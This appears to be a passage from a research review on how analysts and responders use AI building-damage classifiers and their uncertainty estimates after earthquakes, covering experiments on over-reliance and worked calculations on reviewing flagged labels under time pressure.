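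The stakes were also low. Participants in the aftershock experiment could earn a bonus of ten US cents for each correct answer in the few trials drawn for payment. No real patients were at risk when participants chose where to land. Korporaal and colleagues recommend shorter time limits and physical measures of stress such as skin conductance. They also suggest giving people a second task, such as remembering a sequence of numbers, to test whether they can still use a map when their attention is divided.

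The uncertainty was also easier to trust than a classifier's. The landing-site instructions explained why the slopes were uncertain and how wrong they could be, and the dots were right by design. People who use a damage map repeatedly will find that some flagged labels are correct and some unflagged ones are wrong. Tests with static maps and reliable dots can't show how people would adjust to this.

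Emergency professionals have helped design aftershock maps. Schneider and colleagues interviewed five US emergency managers before their experiment and built its main task around what the managers wanted to know, including where a bad surprise was possible. A research plan, *Visualization of Aftershock Forecasts Driven by User Needs*, proposed workshops with groups that include emergency managers and urban search-and-rescue teams, followed by an experiment with users. In a follow-up, *Prototyping Aftershock Forecast Maps and Products Based on User Needs*, Schneider and Artigas (2024) showed draft maps to workshop participants from the United States, Mexico and El Salvador, then revised the maps based on their comments. Such comments can show what professionals find useful or confusing, but not whether the maps improve their decisions. Schneider and Artigas list task-based online experiments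 as an idea for future testing.

Schneider and colleagues also suggest a task much closer to how damage maps are used, in which participants allocate search-and-rescue teams across a map using both the forecast and its uncertainty. Researchers could run this task on damage labels from a past earthquake, with a field survey as the reference, and count how many collapsed buildings the teams reach before time runs out, with and without the uncertainty shown.

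## People deciding with uncertain AI advice against the clock

Searches of the web and of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment in which analysts or responders used a damage classifier's labels both with and without its uncertainty estimates. They also did not find the companion study that Hertel and colleagues announced in 2025, on including uncertainty in maps to improve emergency decisions.

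The evidence is indirect because some experiments used damaged buildings but did not show participants uncertainty estimates, while others showed these estimates in unrelated tasks such as predicting incomes.

In *Structured AI decision-making in disaster management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) tested people with first-hand experience of disasters: 12 from rescue or relief operations, 30 volunteers and 19 victims. The participants judged social-media posts, satellite images and drone images without AI advice, and each group was right between 61% and 66% of the time. A software agent that received the classifiers' confidence scores was right 88% of the time. The participants didn't see these scores, so the experiment can't show what they would have done with them.

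### Wrong advice about damaged buildings

Morrison, Shin and colleagues (2023) ran the closest available experiment, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making*. Sixty online participants in the United States graded damage in satellite images after a short training session. They received advice that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had collected it from people who had done the same task earlier.

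Each participant saw four pairs of images from before and after a disaster, and judged each pair five times:

1. From the images alone.
2. With the supposed AI's damage level.
3. With marks showing where the AI saw damage.
4. With a short text on each mark.
5. With an overall explanation.

The advice gave the right damage level for three of the pairs and the wrong one for the fourth. To find out which explanations would protect people from the wrong advice, Morrison and colleagues compared four kinds: a causal argument for the damage, a comparison of the before and after images, the extent of damage to one building, and the number of damaged buildings in the image.

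With three of the four kinds of text, participants gave up correct answers to agree with the AI's wrong advice, which is called over-reliance. With the fourth kind, causal arguments, accuracy rose steeply when the texts appeared. The difference between causal arguments and each of the other kinds was statistically significant. One participant wrote that the AI's poor reasoning had convinced them that their original answer was right.

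However, only 15 people saw each kind of explanation with wrong advice, and each kind came with a different image. The causal argument came with an image of a wildfire, and the others came with images of a hurricane and two floods. Burned houses may be easier to recognise than flooded ones, which would have given participants with the wildfire image better reason to trust their own judgement.

Causal arguments also did some harm. When the advice had the right damage level but marked the wrong place, participants who saw a causal argument were more likely than those who saw a before-and-after comparison or a description of one building's damage to move their own marker there. Their confidence rose as they did so.

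Two features of the experiment probably made over-reliance less likely than it would be after a real disaster. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw any advice, so they could return to it, whereas an analyst checking a damage map usually sees the label immediately. Participants also spent an average of 29 minutes, including training, on 20 judgements, or well over a minute each.

The advice included no uncertainty estimate. More participants might have kept their correct answers if the wrong damage level had come with a stated probability of 55%, and more might have switched to it if the error had been a confident one, with a stated probability of 98%.

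### Stated confidence in other tasks

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested the effect of stated confidence by asking participants to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. According to Morrison and colleagues, people trusted the AI more when its confidence was high, and explanations of single predictions made no difference. But better-placed trust alone did not make the final decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may also need knowledge that the AI lacks.

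For example, suppose an AI is right on 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A person who follows the AI on the easy cases and decides the hard ones alone is relying on it in exactly the right cases.

| Person's own accuracy on hard cases | AI alone | Person and AI together |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 75% | 85% |

In the top row, the person can see from the confidence score exactly when to take over, but does no better than the AI would have. In damage mapping, the hard cases might be roofs that are blurred or in shadow, and an analyst looking at the same image may be no more accurate than the classifier.

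A later online experiment with 445 people was more encouraging. People who saw an AI's prediction with a picture of its uncertainty made significantly better decisions than people who saw only the prediction or had no AI. The researchers had calibrated the uncertainty beforehand, which few makers of damage classifiers do. In a second experiment with 600 people, they compared a single value with a full distribution, and a needle on a dial with a plot of dots, but neither choice made a meaningful difference. The choice of display mattered much more in the experiments with aftershock maps, perhaps because people there had to compare two places by their colours.

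A model can also express uncertainty as a set of possible labels. In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) gave people either conformal sets or fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets. Unlike fixed-size sets, conformal sets grow when the model is less sure, so their size indicates uncertainty. On a damage map, the set "no damage, destroyed" would also show an analyst what to look for, which a grey "uncertain" mark does not.

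Time pressure changes how people use AI assistance. Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance, both with and without time pressure. Some kinds were more useful under pressure. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from people who didn't. A display that does well in an unhurried test could therefore do badly in the first hours after an earthquake, and the best display may differ between analysts.

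Experience might help people use uncertainty well. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with an online sample and found support for it. The sample was not a group of rescue coordinators, so the size of the benefit for professionals is still unknown.

The AI's accuracy probably matters too. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and HHAI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus used classifiers whose accuracy ranged upwards from well below human level. Some participants saw only the AI's top answer. Others saw every possible answer, shaded darker where the AI was more confident. An experiment on damage labels would also need to vary the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that beats analysts on familiar disasters may do worse than they do on a new one. Analysts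 who learn to trust its confidence during a hurricane season may keep trusting it after an earthquake.

Little is known about how such trust develops with maps. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) finds few experiments on the question, and in those it describes, researchers inferred trust from people's choices instead of measuring it.

### Uncertainty on every label, or only flagged labels

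A team can show a classifier's uncertainty beside every label and let people decide each case, or it can accept the confident labels automatically and send only the uncertain ones to a person.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) compared policies for dividing decisions between an AI and people in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, who saw the AI's full prediction.

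The participants underused the AI mainly because they were too sure of their own judgement, and less because they doubted the AI. Both mistakes can lead to the same decision. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a house a 95% probability of being intact. An analyst who is right 80% of the time thinks the house is damaged. If the analyst's mistakes are independent of the classifier's,

odds that the house is intact = (0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) = 4.75

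The label has an 83% probability of being correct, so the analyst should accept it. An analyst who wrongly believes they are right 98% of the time would put that probability at 28% and overrule the label. An analyst who judges their own accuracy correctly but treats the classifier's 95% as if it were 70% would put it at 37% and also overrule the label. Showing the overconfident analyst how often their past corrections were right might address the cause of their error, but telling them how good the classifier is would not.

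Automating confident labels suits fact-checking better than damage mapping if the fact-checking AI makes few confident errors. Hertel and colleagues' network sometimes gave destroyed buildings a very low probability of being destroyed, and automation would leave those errors on the map. Showing the uncertainty beside every label gives reviewers a chance to notice them, but reviewers who put less effort into confident cases will miss many.

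The deadline also limits how many labels a team can check. At 30 seconds per building, one analyst would need 83 hours to check every label in a town of 10,000 buildings. In practice, a team that shows uncertainty on every label will still leave most of them unchecked, and its choice of which to check will be less systematic.

Unflagged labels may look safer than they are, particularly to people in a hurry. *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations* (Kern, Hüttenbrenner et al., 2026) reviews how responders decide under pressure. Experienced responders rarely compare options. They recognise a familiar pattern, think through the first plausible action and take it. This is fast, but it can fail when the situation only looks familiar. In 2013, firefighters in West, Texas, fought a fire at a fertiliser depot much as they would an ordinary building fire. Ammonium nitrate in the depot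 exploded and killed several of them.

A plain "no damage" label could act as such a familiar cue, leading a coordinator to move on without asking how it was produced. Kern and colleagues report no experiment on this and don't discuss damage maps, but they warn that systems that supply a lot of raw data can add to mental load instead of improving decisions. A percentage beside each of 10,000 buildings might well have that effect. A short list of buildings to look at, each with a reason, would better fit how responders work.

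### Two thousand flags and six hours

Suppose the classifier has labelled those 10,000 buildings and 1,000 of the labels are wrong. It flags 2,000 labels, of which 400 are wrong. The other 600 errors are among the 8,000 unflagged labels.

One analyst who spends 30 seconds on each of 2,000 flags needs nearly 17 hours. The rescue teams want the map in six hours, so the analyst can check only 720 flags, leaving 1,280 unchecked.

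The analyst also makes mistakes. Suppose they correct 70% of the wrong labels they see, and spoil 5% of the right ones by changing them. Checking a flagged label then reduces the number of errors on average only if

0.70 × share wrong > 0.05 × (1 − share wrong)

The analyst does as much harm as good when about 7% of the flagged labels are wrong (0.05 ÷ 0.75), and more harm than good when fewer are wrong. The table shows the result of checking 720 flags at different error rates.

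| Flags that are wrong | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Change in the number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 227 | 20 | 207 fewer |
| 20% | 101 | 29 | 72 fewer |
| 6.7% | 34 | 34 | none |
| 5% | 25 | 34 | 9 more |

In this town, 20% of the flags are wrong. If the analyst takes them in random order, six hours of work reduces the number of errors from 1,000 to 928. An analyst who made no mistakes and had time for every flag would have reduced it to 600. The deadline and the analyst's own mistakes prevent most of that possible reduction.

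An analyst short of time can correct more errors by checking the most uncertain labels first. If the 720 most uncertain flagged labels include 220 errors instead of the 144 expected by chance, the analyst corrects 154 of them and wrongly changes 25 correct labels, which leaves 871 errors. This gain depends entirely on how well the uncertainty scores rank the flagged labels, so yes-or-no flags without scores would not provide it.

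The team must also decide what to do with the 1,280 unchecked flags. Withholding those labels would leave an eighth of the town blank, while publishing them would add about 180 known risks to the map. Publishing them with a visible "not checked" mark seems better than either, although no experiment has tested how responders would interpret the mark.

In this example, 7.5% of the unflagged labels are wrong, just above the break-even rate, so having this analyst check them would hardly improve the map. Checking a few at random is still useful for spotting confident errors.

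### When the mistakes have different costs

The 7% figure gives all errors equal weight. The losses assumed earlier were 4 team-hours for an unnecessary search and 60 for skipping a collapsed building. With these losses, the break-even rate depends on the label.

| Flagged label | A correction saves | A spoiled label costs | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 60 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Destroyed | 4 | 60 | 52% |

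Checking flagged "no damage" labels is worthwhile even if only one in two hundred is wrong, but checking flagged "destroyed" labels does harm unless more than half are wrong, because the analyst will occasionally tell rescuers to skip a collapsed house by mistake. A team could therefore let one analyst change "no damage" to "destroyed" but require a second opinion for the opposite change.

Second opinions reduce the number of flags analysts can check. Three analysts can make 2,160 checks in six hours. They can divide all 2,000 flags among themselves, or all three can check the same 720 and decide by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote corrects 78% of the wrong labels and wrongly changes only 0.7% of the right ones.

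| Flags that are wrong | One analyst per flag, 2,000 flags | Three analysts per flag, 720 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 fewer errors | 109 fewer errors |
| 5% | 25 more errors | 23 fewer errors |

Covering more buildings is better when many flagged labels are wrong. If few are wrong, the main danger is changing correct labels to wrong ones, and voting prevents most of these errors. Voting also lowers the break-even rate for flagged "destroyed" labels from 52% to about 12%.

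All these results depend on the analyst's error rates, which most teams don't know. Teams could measure these rates by mixing buildings whose condition is already known into the queue. Reviewing 40 such buildings takes 20 minutes. If 20 of them carry wrong labels, the estimate of how often the analyst corrects them will be rough, and a true rate of 70% could easily come out as 50% or 90%. But even a rough estimate would be enough to identify an analyst who approves almost everything.

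### Too many flags

An analyst who starts out careful may come to approve almost every flagged label if few of them are wrong. When 45% are wrong, nearly every second check finds an error, but when 5% are wrong, the analyst finds one only about every ten minutes and may learn to expect none. Lowering the flagging threshold to catch more errors adds mostly correct labels to the review, so it can make the analyst less attentive to the wrong ones.

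Direct evidence of this in damage assessment is weak. Dcruz and colleagues report that people became less accurate as they completed more rounds of their task, and attribute this to disaster fatigue. They base the claim on one person from each group, the one who completed the most rounds:

| | Rounds completed by that person | Their accuracy | Accuracy of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue or relief operations | 18 | 58.9% | 65.2% |
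| Volunteers | 17 | 63.5% | 61.3% |
| Victims | 51 | 59.2% | 65.8% |

The volunteer did better than the other two people in the group, but they may have been less accurate from the start, since the figures compare different people rather than one person's early and late answers. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to track each person's accuracy over time, ideally with the harder images spread evenly.

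If analysts do tire, the effect on review could be large. Suppose that in the sixth hour an analyst corrects only 50% of the wrong labels and spoils 10% of the right ones. The break-even rate rises from 7% to 17%. An analyst who started with the most uncertain labels will by then be checking ones that are less likely to be wrong. If 15% of the 120 flagged labels checked in that hour are wrong, the analyst corrects nine and spoils ten. Stopping an hour early would have given a slightly better map, and a rest or a change of analyst would probably have been better still.

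### When the analyst and the classifier make the same mistake

The examples so far assume that the analyst can see what is wrong. Suppose instead that half of the flagged errors involve damage invisible from above. The analyst still corrects 70% of the visible errors, but that is only 35% of all flagged errors, and the break-even rate rises from 7% to 12.5%.

Shared mistakes limit what a person and a classifier can achieve together, much as they limit an ensemble. Suppose each gets 150 of 1,000 houses wrong. If their mistakes are independent, an analyst who settled every disagreement correctly would get about 98% right. If they make the same 150 mistakes, accuracy stays at 85% however well the analyst understands the uncertainty. The income experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this problem also occurs in practice.

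Some overlap is likely because damage classifiers learn from people's labels. Seeing the classifier's label first could increase it, as happened when participants in Morrison and colleagues' study abandoned correct answers.

In the volunteer review after the Venezuelan earthquakes, the choice of images limited what reviewers could check. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team left out the radar-based damage estimates because volunteers would have struggled to confirm them by eye. This was sensible, since a volunteer who sees an intact roof might wrongly reject a radar signal caused by real damage. But damage that only radar detected then received no human review.

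A finished map may not show such gaps. *Earthquake in Venezuela*, a product list from the International Charter Space and Major Disasters, a partnership of space agencies, includes building damage described as "AI generated, Human validated". A coordinator can't tell from those words which buildings people checked, or whether they had a better image than the classifier. Recording both facts for each building would take little space and let the coordinator send a drone to a house that people had checked only from above.
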